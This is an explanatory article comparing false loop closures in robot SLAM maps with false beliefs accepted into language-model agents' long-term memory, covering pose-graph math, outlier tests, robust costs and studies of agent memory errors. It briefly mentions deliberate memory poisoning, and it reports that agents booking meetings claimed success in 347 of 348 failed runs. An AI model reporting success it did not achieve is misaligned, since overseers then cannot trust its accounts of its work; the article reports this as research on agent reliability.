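# Protecting an agent's long-term memory from a single false belief it has accepted

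## What agents store, and what it means to accept a false belief

Robots and software agents that work for days or weeks depend on long-term memory. They record what they learn and read it later, often when nothing else remains of the earlier work. A mobile robot's memory is mostly a map. An agent built on a large language model is a program that pursues a task by producing text and calling other software, and its memory is usually a collection of notes. *Agent memory* is whatever an agent stores outside its model weights (the numbers set by training) and reads in later sessions.

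One wrong entry can do widespread harm because later entries and actions build on it. In robot mapping, the problem is called false loop closure. Roboticists have tried since at least the early 2000s to keep such errors out of the map, and since about 2012 they have also built practical methods for handling the ones that get in. Researchers on language-model agents encountered the problem later, both as accidental errors and as memory poisoning, in which someone deliberately gets an agent to store a false or harmful entry.

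### A robot's map

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to map the building and work out its own position in it at the same time. Roboticists call this simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM, and many SLAM systems store the map as a *pose graph*. Grisetti, Kümmerle and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial on Graph-Based SLAM* that each node is a pose, meaning the robot's position and heading at one moment, and each link is a measured relation between two poses.

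Most links come from *odometry*, the robot's step-by-step measurement of its own motion from wheel counts, cameras or inertial sensors. Odometry is accurate over short distances but drifts over long ones. In their survey of the field, *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping*, Cadena, Carlone and colleagues (2016) put the drift of good camera-and-inertial methods below 0.5% of the distance travelled, which still allows up to ten metres of error after two kilometres. A map made from odometry alone also never joins up. If a robot drives around a block and returns to its starting point, the map records that point as a new place. Cadena and colleagues compare the result to an "infinite corridor".

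To correct drift, the system adds a *loop closure*, a link between two poses that may lie hours apart, when the robot seems to be back at a place it has seen before. One good loop closure lets the system correct the drift along the whole loop and find shortcuts between places that odometry had put far apart. The system's *front end* turns sensor data into links. It compares the present image or laser scan with earlier ones, checks whether the geometry fits, and proposes a loop closure. The *back end* then computes the map that fits all the links best.

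Suppose a robot is mapping an office building whose east and west wings are forty metres apart and built to the same plan. It maps the east corridor in the morning and enters the west corridor in the afternoon. The doors have the same spacing and the lamps hang at the same height, so the scans match and the geometric check passes. The front end proposes a loop closure, and the back end places the two wings on top of each other in the map. The cause is *perceptual aliasing*, which occurs when different places produce the same sensor signature. It depends on the sensor as much as on the building, since two rooms that look the same to a flat laser scanner may look quite different to a camera.

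The robot measured every distance in the west corridor correctly, but the system attached those measurements to the wrong place. The resulting link is a *false loop closure*. *TACO* (Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer, 2026), which presents a recent method for building robust maps, follows the field's usual terminology in calling a link from a wrong association an *outlier* and a link from a right one, however noisy, an *inlier*.

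### A language-model agent's notes

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so its memory must be stored elsewhere. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how its coding assistant, Claude Code, uses ordinary text files for this. For example, during a session the model might *observe* a failing test and a user's remark that the tests need a local copy of Redis, a database program. It *extracts* the part that may matter later and *writes* a line to a file. The next session begins with an empty context. Claude Code *retrieves* the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of an index file called MEMORY.md, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them. The model then *acts* on the line by starting Redis before the tests. It occasionally *rewrites* the notes, for instance to move detail out of the index.

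Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a similar facility for developers, with commands to view, create, replace and delete. The tool also adds an instruction for the model to check its memory first and to assume that its context may be lost at any moment. This encourages the model to keep writing things down, including things it has only half established.

*Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generalises the cycle into extraction, storage, retrieval and "evolution", meaning later revision. It treats every such memory as a graph, with entries as nodes and the relations between them as links. A plain log is then a chain, much like a path recorded by odometry alone.

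*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, separates raw records of what happened from the critiques and general rules that a model makes out of them. A *source record* is an observation, log or user statement that the system keeps as it received it. A *derived entry* is a summary, rule or conclusion that the agent inferred. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), agents spent thirty hours on a simulated island with a reset every hour. They kept the two kinds of entry in separate files that carried over between resets, an append-only log for events and another file for beliefs and techniques.

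When an agent rewrites a memory, it can correct one part and leave another part false. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent next observed a kitchen and an empty pot. The update corrected the room but kept the substance, and the claim about the pot stayed in memory even after the agent saw the pot empty in later observations. The claim eventually became vague and dropped out of the notes without ever being corrected.

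### What counts as an accepted false belief

An *accepted false belief* is a wrong association that has passed the entry check and that the agent now uses as if it were true.

An association links things, such as two corridors, a user and a preference, or an error message and its cause. It is wrong if it was false when the agent wrote it, regardless of how well it was supported. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited whether an agent's conversation history supports the memories it writes. In one of their examples, the history describes a woman who aspires to set up a sports academy, but the memory records that she is actively building it. The history does not support that entry, though it would be true by luck if she had already started building. An entry can also be fully supported by the history and still be false, for example if the user lied.

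The entry check determines whether a proposed entry is stored in memory. In a robot, it is the image match and the geometric test. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's description, the model saves what it judges would be useful in a future conversation, and that description includes no separate test of truth. The developer documentation comes closer to such a test, with advice to mark a software feature complete only after an end-to-end test.

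The definition excludes ordinary measurement noise. Olson and Agarwal (2013), in *Inference on Networks of Mixtures for Robust Robot Mapping*, give the example of a loop closure with a stated uncertainty of one metre. An error of seventy centimetres is noise, which the back end is designed to handle. If the robot was somewhere else entirely, ten metres away, the error is ten standard deviations. The back end's error model gives such an error almost no probability, so the back end bends the map to make the link fit. A large error is not always a false association, though. When Olson and Agarwal investigated the faulty maps of a team of robots exploring an urban environment, the cause was often odometry. They had assumed 15% noise, but robots caught on small obstacles produced errors of 100%. These were gross measurement errors, since no two places had been confused, but the resulting bad position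 estimates caused some false loop closures to be favoured over true ones.

A fact that was once true but is now outdated is also a separate problem. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents book a meeting through a calendar service that took participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests" without notice, and agents with the earlier experience often kept using the old name. On tasks where the documentation left out what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. The harm looks like that of a false belief, but the repair differs because the old records do support the old entry, and only checking the service again can show that it is outdated.

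An agent can also retrieve a correct entry in a situation where it doesn't apply. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that takes "X" for a mathematical symbol when the user means the social network, because past conversations were mostly academic. Another of their examples is carrying driving habits from the United States over to the United Kingdom. They use "false memory" for these failures as well as for learned coincidences and conflicts with new knowledge. The narrower definition excludes cases where the stored entry is correct within its own scope, since deleting the entry would lose something true.

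Last, a model can misread accurate notes and give one wrong answer. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, scores extraction, updating and question answering separately, so researchers can distinguish this error from damage to the memory itself. If only the answer was wrong, the next session still starts from accurate notes, unless someone adds the wrong answer to them.

Three cases put the definition under some strain.

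*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that meets repeated timeouts from a service, API X, and stores "API X failed". The entry is true of those calls, but later sessions use it as a claim about the service's condition, which the agent never observed directly. If the service was only limiting the rate of requests, that claim was false from the start and the entry is an accepted false belief. If the service was down at the time and has since recovered, the entry is stale. The definition therefore has to apply to the claim that later sessions act on, rather than to the literal meaning of the entry.

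One of the island agents had recorded as a fact that a certain rock could not be placed. Hours into the run, it tried again at a greater height and succeeded. The same rock turned out to produce new building blocks when it hit the ground hard. If the note came from a failed attempt lower down, the agent had accepted a false belief by generalising wrongly from a sound observation. The note would have been true if it had said "could not place the rock at this height", so a belief can be false solely because the agent dropped a qualification.

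After the calendar service changed, it accepted the outdated request, ignored the "attendees" field it no longer recognized, and stored an event with no participants. The agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs where the documentation was complete. The old note about "attendees" is stale. But if an agent then wrote "event scheduled with Grace and Erin" into its memory, that entry would be false from the day it was written, so a stale entry can lead to a false one in a single step.

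### Matching the parts of the two systems

The resemblance between the two kinds of memory suggests the following pairs. They are a hypothesis, and some may not survive a closer look.

| Robot mapping | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Pose with its sensor data | Source record |
| Odometry from each pose to the next | Time order of the log |
| Loop closure | Derived entry that joins records from different times ("the same fault as last week") |
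| Front end | Extraction of candidate entries |
| Back end | Rewriting of the notes, or the model reconciling them as it reads |
| Perceptual aliasing | Different situations that leave the same text, such as two causes of one timeout |
| False loop closure | Accepted false belief |
| Assumption that odometry contains no outliers | Assumption that source records are genuine |
| Assumption that most loop closures are right | Assumption that most entries are right |

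Olivastri and colleagues state both robot assumptions and build their method on them. The stuck robots in the urban experiment show that the odometry assumption can fail even in robotics. The table also leaves out that a robot's link comes with a stated error, while a line in a text file usually does not.

### Why a stricter entry check is no answer by itself

Stricter criteria for accepting loop closures keep out more false ones, but they also reject true ones. Most SLAM systems already set their thresholds to let through as few false loop closures as possible, Olivastri and colleagues note. Lajoie, Ramtoula and colleagues (2020) observe in *DOOR-SLAM*, which describes a mapping system for teams of robots, that overly cautious place recognition rejects many valid loop closures and leaves the robots' estimated paths less accurate. A system that rejected every loop closure would again map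 its surroundings as an infinite corridor.

Even a cautious robot will eventually accept a false loop closure because, as Olson and Agarwal point out, an extremely low error rate still produces errors over many robot-hours. As an invented example, suppose a detector is wrong once in 10,000 accepted loop closures, independently each time, and the robot accepts 500 a day. The chance of at least one false loop closure among *N* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the error rate. That gives 63% after twenty days and 95% after sixty. For a 95% chance of a year without a false loop closure, the error rate could be at most about one in 3.6 million. Real errors are not independent, though, because a robot that passes the twin corridor every morning meets the same false match each time.

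For language-model memory, the audit by Liu and Zhao has numbers. They took 391 memories that real memory systems had written, of which 313 had support in the conversation history and 78 did not, and asked three models to act as the entry check. Depending on model and method, the check let in between 59% and 90% of the unsupported entries. Showing the Gemma model more of the history raised its acceptance of supported memories from 84% to 97%, and its acceptance of unsupported ones from 67% to 77%. A method that also examined how each memory combined its facts did better on Gemma, at 94% and 59%. Even so, roughly one in seven of the entries it admitted had no support, against one in five with no check at all. On Llama the same method let in more unsupported entries than the simplest check had. (Other models supplied most of the reference labels, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.)

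Asking for more proof led some checking models to reject supported memories. Liu and Zhao had the checking model verify four more details of supported memories, all known to be true. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. A memory must pass every check, so each added question is another chance for the model to misjudge and reject it.

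Those rejections can do serious harm. On questions that depended on a particular memory, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points across the three models, and replacing it with a distorted version raised the rate by 84 to 93 points. Nobody could answer the test questions without the memory, so these results are little guide to how often a missing note matters in daily use.

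Cadena and colleagues concluded that some wrong loop closures will unavoidably reach a robot's back end where perceptual aliasing exists. The field divides its work accordingly. *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2022), a survey of visual loop closure detection, assigns finding loop closures to the front end and rejecting false ones to the back end, which can check a link against the whole history of measurements instead of a single pair of images.

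## How much damage one wrong link does to a map

The standard back end treats all links alike, so the damage from a false loop closure depends on how the back end measures fit.

### The least-squares objective

Olivastri and colleagues give the usual objective:

x̂ = argmin Σ *e*ᵢⱼᵀ Ωᵢⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ, where *e*ᵢⱼ = *h*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ⊟ *z*ᵢⱼ

Here *x* is the list of all poses and *x*ᵢ is pose number *i*. The sum runs over every link (*i*, *j*) in the pose graph, including odometry and loop closures. The robot measured the relation *z*ᵢⱼ between the two poses, and *h*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) is the relation the current map implies. The sign ⊟ is subtraction that accounts for headings wrapping around at 360°, so 359° and 1° are two degrees apart. The result, *e*ᵢⱼ, is the *residual*, the gap between the measurement and the map. On a flat floor it has three components, two for position and one for heading. The information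 matrix Ωᵢⱼ, the inverse of the measurement's covariance, weights the link, so a small stated error means a large weight. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a single number. "Argmin" selects the poses that make the total smallest, and x̂ is the resulting map.

In one dimension, Ω is just 1/σ², where σ is the link's stated standard deviation, and each link adds (*e*/σ)² to the total.

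The square comes from assuming that errors follow a Gaussian bell curve, where the probability density of an error *e* is proportional to exp(−*e*²/2σ²). The densities of independent measurements multiply, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum of squares. The least-squares map is therefore the one under which the measurements were most probable. Bosse, Agamennoni and Gilitschenski (2016), in *Robust Estimation and Applications in Robotics*, point out that the curve has very thin tails. An error of five standard deviations has less than one chance in a million, so the Gaussian assumption nearly rules out a measurement that is completely wrong.

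The loop closure in Olson and Agarwal's illustration has a stated error of one metre but is wrong by ten, which is ten standard deviations. At that distance, the bell curve has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak. In the true map, that link alone adds 100 to the total, as much as a hundred links that are each off by one standard deviation. Suppose the loop has a hundred links with equal stated errors. If the back end spreads the ten metres evenly over them, each is off by a tenth of a standard deviation and adds 0.01. The total drops from 100 to 1, so a back end that minimises the total will bend the whole loop a little rather than leave one link badly wrong.

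Olson and Agarwal added 1, 10 and then 100 false loop closures to the Intel data set, a standard benchmark from a real robot. With an ordinary least-squares back end, the maps became increasingly deformed overall. For scale, the version of the data set used in Sünderhauf and Protzel's *Switchable Constraints for Robust Pose Graph SLAM* (2012) has 943 poses and 894 correct loop closures.

### Ten steps and one false loop closure

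An invented example in one dimension is small enough to solve by hand. A robot drives down a corridor in ten steps. Its odometry measures each as 1 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and in fact each step is exactly 1 m. At the end, the front end accepts a false loop closure that puts the robot back at the start, also with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If *d*₁ to *d*₁₀ are the step lengths in the map and *L* is their sum, the back end has to minimise

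Σ(*d*ₖ − 1)²/0.1² + *L*²/0.1²

All the steps have the same stated error, so they all shrink by the same amount. At the minimum, each step has lost 10/11 of a metre and is now 0.09 m long. The end of the corridor is at 0.91 m instead of 10 m.

The ten correct measurements had almost no effect against the one wrong loop closure, because each covers a different metre of the corridor and their errors add up. The variance of the whole chain is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, against 0.01 for the loop closure. Least squares takes a weighted average of the two estimates of the end point, 10 m from the chain and 0 m from the loop closure, and gives the loop closure ten times the weight.

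Minimizing the objective strongly favors the wrong map. With the corridor at its true length, the ten steps add nothing to the total and the false link adds (10/0.1)² = 10,000. In the squashed corridor, all eleven links are off by 0.91 m, but the total is only 909.

The damage also reaches parts of the map outside the loop. If the robot drives ten more steps down the corridor, odometry measures them correctly, but the map adds them to the wrong end point. The robot is then 20 m from the start, but the map places it at 10.9 m.

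A single score for the damage can be misleading. One common measure, relative pose error, compares each step in the map with the true step and takes the root mean square. For the squashed corridor it is 0.91 m. A different map might have nine steps exactly right and all 9.09 m of error in the tenth. Most people would rather have that map, but its relative pose error is 2.9 m, about three times as high. Olivastri and colleagues found the same reversal in real trajectories, where both relative pose error and the usual measure of global accuracy gave better scores to maps distorted almost beyond recognition than to maps that had kept their local shape.

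### How large an error the chi-square test can catch

The squashed corridor is easy to prevent if the system checks the loop closure against the odometry first. Odometry predicts 10 m and the loop closure gives 0 m. The variance of that difference, if both are sound, is the sum of their variances, 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. The *chi-square test* divides the squared difference by this variance:

10²/0.11 ≈ 909

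For a correct link, the value would be below 3.84 in 95% of cases. The value here is 909, far above that threshold, so the test rejects the link. It would reject any difference above √(3.84 × 0.11), about 0.65 m, but it also rejects one correct link in twenty.

The 0.65 m assumes that odometry was exactly right. With ordinary noise, a false link off by 0.65 m fails the test only about half the time. A more useful figure is the *minimal detectable bias*, which the geodesist Baarda introduced in the 1960s. It is the smallest error that a test will find with a chosen probability, and the glossary of the International Association of Geodesy describes it as a measure of a system's sensitivity to undetected errors. For a single suspect measurement, *Minimal Detectable and Identifiable Biases for quality control* (Imparato, Teunissen and Tiberius, 2018) multiplies the standard deviation of the estimated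 error by a factor that depends on the false-alarm rate and the chosen probability. For 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the factor is 2.8, which gives 0.93 m in the corridor.

The order of the checks matters. Suppose the system accepted the false link because the images matched, and tests only later links against the map. The robot turns round, drives five steps back and correctly recognises the place it passed at the fifth step. In the squashed map those two poses are 4.5 m apart, and the test gives 237. The system rejects a true loop closure because it conflicts with a false one. Olson and Agarwal's urban robots had a similar problem when bad position estimates counted against correct loop closures.

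Another version of the test examines each link separately after the back end has computed the map. It is much weaker on long loops. If a false loop closure in the ten-step corridor is off by 2 m, least squares leaves an error of 0.18 m on each of the eleven links. This is under two standard deviations, so every link passes, although comparing the loop closure with the whole chain would have given 36. The largest error that can pass the link-by-link test is 2.2 m for ten steps and 196 m for a thousand. With the whole-chain comparison, the limit for a thousand steps is only 6.2 m.

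Olivastri and colleagues describe this weakness in the first stage of their own method, which tests links one at a time and is most vulnerable on long stretches with no accepted loop closure. The method gives odometry extra weight while it computes the map, which leaves more of the contradiction on the suspect link. In the corridor example, a tenfold weight would leave half of the contradiction there instead of an eleventh. A second stage then re-examines the accepted links with switch variables, numbers that can reduce a link's influence on the map.

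If the odometry is much worse, with a standard deviation of 3 m for each step, the chain's variance is 90. The test then gives 10²/90.01 ≈ 1.1, so the false link passes easily, and least squares puts the end of the corridor about a millimetre from the start. A false link would have to be off by at least 18.6 m to fail the test, and the corridor is only 10 m long.

Even a robot with good odometry becomes very uncertain of its position if it drives far enough. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the variance reaches 90 m² after 9,000 steps. The weaker the other evidence, the further a false link can pull the map and the less likely the test is to detect it. A true loop closure also helps most where other evidence is weak, so refusing links there does not solve the problem.

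Suppose a radio beacon had independently placed the robot at 10 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The test would then give 386, and it would catch any error above about 1 m, even with the bad odometry. Measurements of the corridor's width, however many or precise, would not have helped, because a system can detect a false link only to the extent that other evidence constrains the same quantity.

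### Detecting an error and finding its source

Even the value of 909 shows only that something in the loop is wrong. All eleven links in the squashed map have the same residual, so the residuals can't be used to identify the loop closure as the bad link. A robot caught on a kerb at the start, with its wheels turning for ten steps, would record the same eleven measurements, but the loop closure would be right and the odometry wrong. When the back end attributes the error to the loop closure, it relies on the assumption that odometry contains no outliers.

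Imparato and colleagues distinguish detecting an error from identifying its source by defining a *minimal identifiable bias*, the smallest error that a test will attribute to the right measurement with a chosen probability. It is never smaller than the minimal detectable bias when several measurements are under suspicion. How much larger it is depends on redundancy, the number of measurements beyond those needed to fix the unknowns. In a surveying triangle with nine measurements and four unknowns, it was over 25% larger at a 10% false-alarm rate. For a satellite receiver with six GPS satellites and only two spare measurements, the identifiable error was more than four times the detectable one, as calculated by the usual formula, which assumes only one measurement is suspect. Identification was far easier with 17 satellites from two systems, which gave twelve spare measurements.

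The ten-step corridor has eleven measurements and ten unknowns. One spare measurement is enough to reveal a contradiction but not to locate the error.

An ambiguous match may still be partly usable. *When to Trust the BIM* (2026) describes a method for robots that combine laser scans with a digital model of a building. The method corrects a robot's estimated position and orientation only in the directions on which the candidate explanations agree. In the office building with twin wings, a robot could use a match to work out how far along a corridor it is without deciding which corridor it is in.

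### Breakdown point and the Huber cost

An alternative to testing each link is to change the objective so that a wrong link has less effect. Statisticians compare such methods by their *breakdown point*, the largest share of outliers an estimator can tolerate before its error can become arbitrarily large. If four measurements of a door are close to 0.9 m and a fifth is 900 m, the mean is over 180 m, while the median stays near 0.9 m. The mean would grow without limit if the bad measurement did. Bosse and colleagues give the breakdown point as 0% for the mean and 50% for the median, the highest possible value.

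Like the mean, a least-squares estimate can be moved any distance by a single bad measurement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* that basic maximum-likelihood estimators of this kind have a breakdown point of zero. In the ten-step corridor, a false loop closure that put the robot 1,000 m behind the start would drag the end point to about −908 m. A breakdown point describes the worst case, and few detectors would propose such a link, but an error of forty metres is enough to ruin the map of an office building.

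The best-known repair is the *Huber cost*, named after the statistician Peter Huber. With *u* = *e*/σ for the residual in standard deviations and *k* for a threshold, a link adds

*u*² if |*u*| ≤ *k*, and 2*k*|*u*| − *k*² if |*u*| > *k*

Errors below the threshold are penalized as before. Above it, the penalty grows linearly with the error. A link's pull on the map is the slope of its penalty, so the pull stops growing. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls robust penalties of this general kind standard in pose-graph mapping.

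With the good odometry and a Huber cost (*k* = 1) on the false loop closure in the corridor, each step shrinks by 0.1 m instead of 0.91 m, and the end point is at 9 m. That is a large improvement, and it would be the same if the false link were off by a kilometre. But the map is still wrong by a metre, and the error grows by 0.1 m with each step, so after a thousand steps the end point would be off by 100 m. With the bad odometry, the Huber cost changes nothing. The steps shrink so easily that the loop closure's residual never reaches the threshold, and the end point is again a millimetre from the start.

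The published breakdown points for the Huber cost seem to conflict. Bosse and colleagues put it at 50% for estimating one number from repeated measurements. *Huber means on Riemannian manifolds* (2024) proves that Huber means on curved spaces also have a breakdown point of at least 50%. But Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, write that a single bad outlier can compromise the Huber cost in a pose graph.

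Both can be true because the problems differ. When a hundred measurements concern the same number, ninety-nine others counter a single outlier. The ten steps of the corridor each measure a different distance. If the back end applies the Huber cost to all eleven links and the false loop closure has a stated error of 0.05 m, the closure's maximum pull is twice that of any step. The whole chain then shifts to fit the closure, and the end point lands 2.5 cm from the start. Plain least squares would have put it 24 cm away, so the robust cost makes the map worse in this case.

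Tests on larger maps fit this explanation. Sünderhauf and Protzel added 100 false loop closures to a simulated city grid with 3,500 poses and 2,099 correct loop closures. Although fewer than 5% of the loop closures were false, a standard back end failed to find the right map even with the Huber cost. *Convex Relaxations for Pose Graph Optimization with Outliers* (2018) reports more success with the Huber cost and two similar ones. When its solvers estimated rotations before positions, they stayed accurate despite many outliers, particularly on well-connected graphs. Such graphs have many routes between the same two places, which provide the repeated measurements that a single corridor lacks.

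To remove an outlier's influence completely, the cost has to become flat for large errors. Lajoie and colleagues use such a cost, *truncated least squares*, which grows as the square of the error up to a limit and stays constant beyond it. In the corridor, with the limit set at 3.84 and good odometry, the cost is 909 if the false link is kept and 3.84 if it is rejected, so the best map correctly places the end point at 10 m. With bad odometry, keeping the link lowers the cost to 1.1, while rejecting it still gives 3.84, so the map with the lowest cost shortens the corridor to a millimetre.

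A flat cost also makes the search harder. Xu and colleagues explain that any cost whose pull vanishes for large errors is non-convex, so it can have several separate low points, and the fast solvers that robots use may stop at the wrong one. The corridor with bad odometry has two low points. A solver that starts from the odometry stops at 10 m, which happens to be correct even though its total cost is higher than at the other low point. If the solver starts from a map that the false link has already bent, it stays there.

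## Honest mistakes in the memory of language-model agents

Researchers can measure how much one false belief harms a language-model agent by deleting it from the agent's notes and running the agent again. Cloos and colleagues did this with an agent from their simulated island. The agent had written all its notes itself, and nobody had attacked it or fed it false information.

### One false belief on the island

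Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code each spent thirty hours on the island with no task except to be curious and explore. They could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects, including twelve cubes and a rock. Each agent then pursued four goals, with one hour and a fresh copy of the island for each goal. Thirteen new agents with empty notes attempted the same goals.

The notes mostly helped. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, the island's highest point, while newcomers got 3.5. Eight experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two newcomers. But experience made little difference in building a single tall tower, and two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

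Agent 7 was among the weakest builders. It had enough material, because it knew it could produce extra cubes by throwing the rock hard. But it had recorded in its memory that the Place command could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. Other agents built towers with Place. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief from the agent's two memory files, then compared the edited agent with the intact one over five one-hour runs on each goal. The edited agent built significantly taller towers.

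The two versions had the same model and, apart from the deleted text, the same notes, so that text probably caused the difference. Comparing good builders with bad ones could not have shown this, because after thirty hours their notes differed in many other ways.

An agent's improvement after a memory entry is deleted does not prove that the entry was false. Agent 1 had correctly noted that a block flies higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire, but it got more objects up there overall, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, a more reliable method that it had turned away from because of the note.

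One agent, selected from thirteen, can't show how common false beliefs are or how much harm a typical one does. According to Cloos and colleagues, some agents recorded no false beliefs, and the others recorded different ones. An agent can also perform poorly because its notes are missing something. Agent 12 never reached a raised platform in thirty hours, and it was the only agent that had not recorded how to combine a jump with a move.

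### Errors in writing

*HaluMem* measures how often memory systems write something false. It contains about 30,000 rounds of generated conversation between an assistant and twenty simulated users, whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years. It also lists almost 15,000 facts that a good memory should hold. In some conversations the assistant mentions something false about the user, which the user does not confirm and the memory system should not store. GPT-4o scored the results.

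| Memory system | Facts it stored | Accuracy of its entries | False remarks it kept out | Updates it made correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 81% | 5% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 52% | 16% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 57% | 26% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 62% | 56% | 25% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 45% | 62% |

MemOS stored the most facts, but it also stored more than half of the assistant's false remarks. Memobase rejected four in five of those remarks but missed most of the true facts. In one of the benchmark's examples, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. The user thanks the assistant and names the friends as Linda and Joseph, but the system stores the assistant's mistake, Mark, as a fact about the user.

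Longer histories made this worse. When the researchers padded each user's history with irrelevant conversation, to about a million tokens (words or parts of words), Supermemory stored more of the facts (53%), but the accuracy of its entries fell from 61% to 30%. Mem0 stored only 3% of the facts.

Most failed updates were omissions. Outright wrong updates made up less than 2% for every system, but that figure makes the systems look more reliable than they are. A system cannot update a fact it never stored, so few facts could have been updated wrongly.

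Agents that learn from experience have a harder job. They have to work out why an attempt succeeded or failed, and often the only feedback is which of the two happened. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed at a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a memory entry:

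- In 70 cases the entry was wrong.
- In 45 the entry was valid but the agent misused it.
- In 41 the entry was valid but did not apply to the task.
- In 28 the agent followed one entry while a better one was available.

In one wrong entry, the agent recorded that a certain lamp task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The agent had drawn this rule from a run whose record contradicted it.

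The number of wrong entries depended on the form of the memory. ExpeL, a method that writes free-form rules, accounted for 31 of the 70. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures taken from successful runs, accounted for only two. Its procedures caused problems mostly when agents misused them or applied them in the wrong place.

The remaining 171 failures had no visible link to memory. An agent's results vary from run to run, and when Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. Many of the tasks that an agent fails after getting a memory are therefore tasks it would have failed anyway.

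An agent can also attach a wrong explanation to something it observed correctly. One of the island agents concluded that the ring travelled farther than other objects because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The simulation has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared measurements that were not alike.

### Errors in retrieval

An agent with accurate notes can still fail to find the right one. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, gives the example of a woman named Amara, who writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. A user asks whether she would write from a distant seaside resort. The system retrieves a vaguer entry, that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and answers "Maybe". The store held enough information to recover the hometown condition, but the search did not return it.

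Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, measured how often this happens. They gave GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten long conversations and combined three ways of storing the conversations with three ways of searching them. Of the five entries that each search returned, 11% to 29% were relevant, depending on the combination. These figures overstate the problem, because when a question needs only one entry, at most 20% of the results can be relevant. The search method made a large difference to the answers, with average accuracy of 57% for keyword search and 77% when a second model chose among the results of a keyword search and a search by meaning.

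Retrieval failures caused wrong answers to between 11% and 46% of all questions. The model had a relevant entry and still answered wrongly in only 4% to 8%. Retrieval failures also include cases where the stored text lacked the necessary detail, so some of them are errors in writing to memory. With the best search method, the retrieval failure rate was 11% for raw conversation and 15% for extracted facts, perhaps because extraction lost some detail.

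Retrieving the right entry helps less when the agent has to act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) studied agents that use software tools. In its hardest tests, the retrieved entries included the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

False memory entries can easily mislead a model. In Liu and Zhao's experiments, when a search returned an invalid memory, the answer contained misinformation in 100% of cases with Gemma and 96% with Qwen.

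A bad search of an agent's notes doesn't change them, so a better search next time would fix the problem. The damage lasts if the agent writes the resulting mistake into its memory.

### How agents copy their own mistakes

Many agents store each finished task with its solution and later retrieve similar tasks as worked examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one predicted a path for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's solution resembled the old solution. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*.

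An old solution is useful if it was right. To see what happens when it was wrong, researchers started each agent with 100 or 180 records and varied what it could add over the next one or two thousand tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
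| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two agents and made almost no difference for the third. The last row is a best case, since an agent in real use rarely has a known answer to check against.

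A second test gives stronger evidence that the errors themselves did the harm. The driving agent retrieved the same examples as before, but the researchers replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones, and it immediately did better. The advantage of using correct paths then grew with more tasks in the versions that stored every path or relied on a model's approval. It shrank in the version with the strict check, and after about 2,000 tasks that agent did better with its own paths.

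An invented example shows how copying multiplies errors. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong when the example it retrieves is right, and 90% when the example is wrong. It stores everything and retrieves one record at random. The share of wrong records, *w*, settles where

*w* = 0.1(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

which gives 50%. Now add a check that stops half of the wrong solutions and none of the right ones. The share settles at about 10%. Such a mediocre check does so much good because every wrong record it stops would have produced others.

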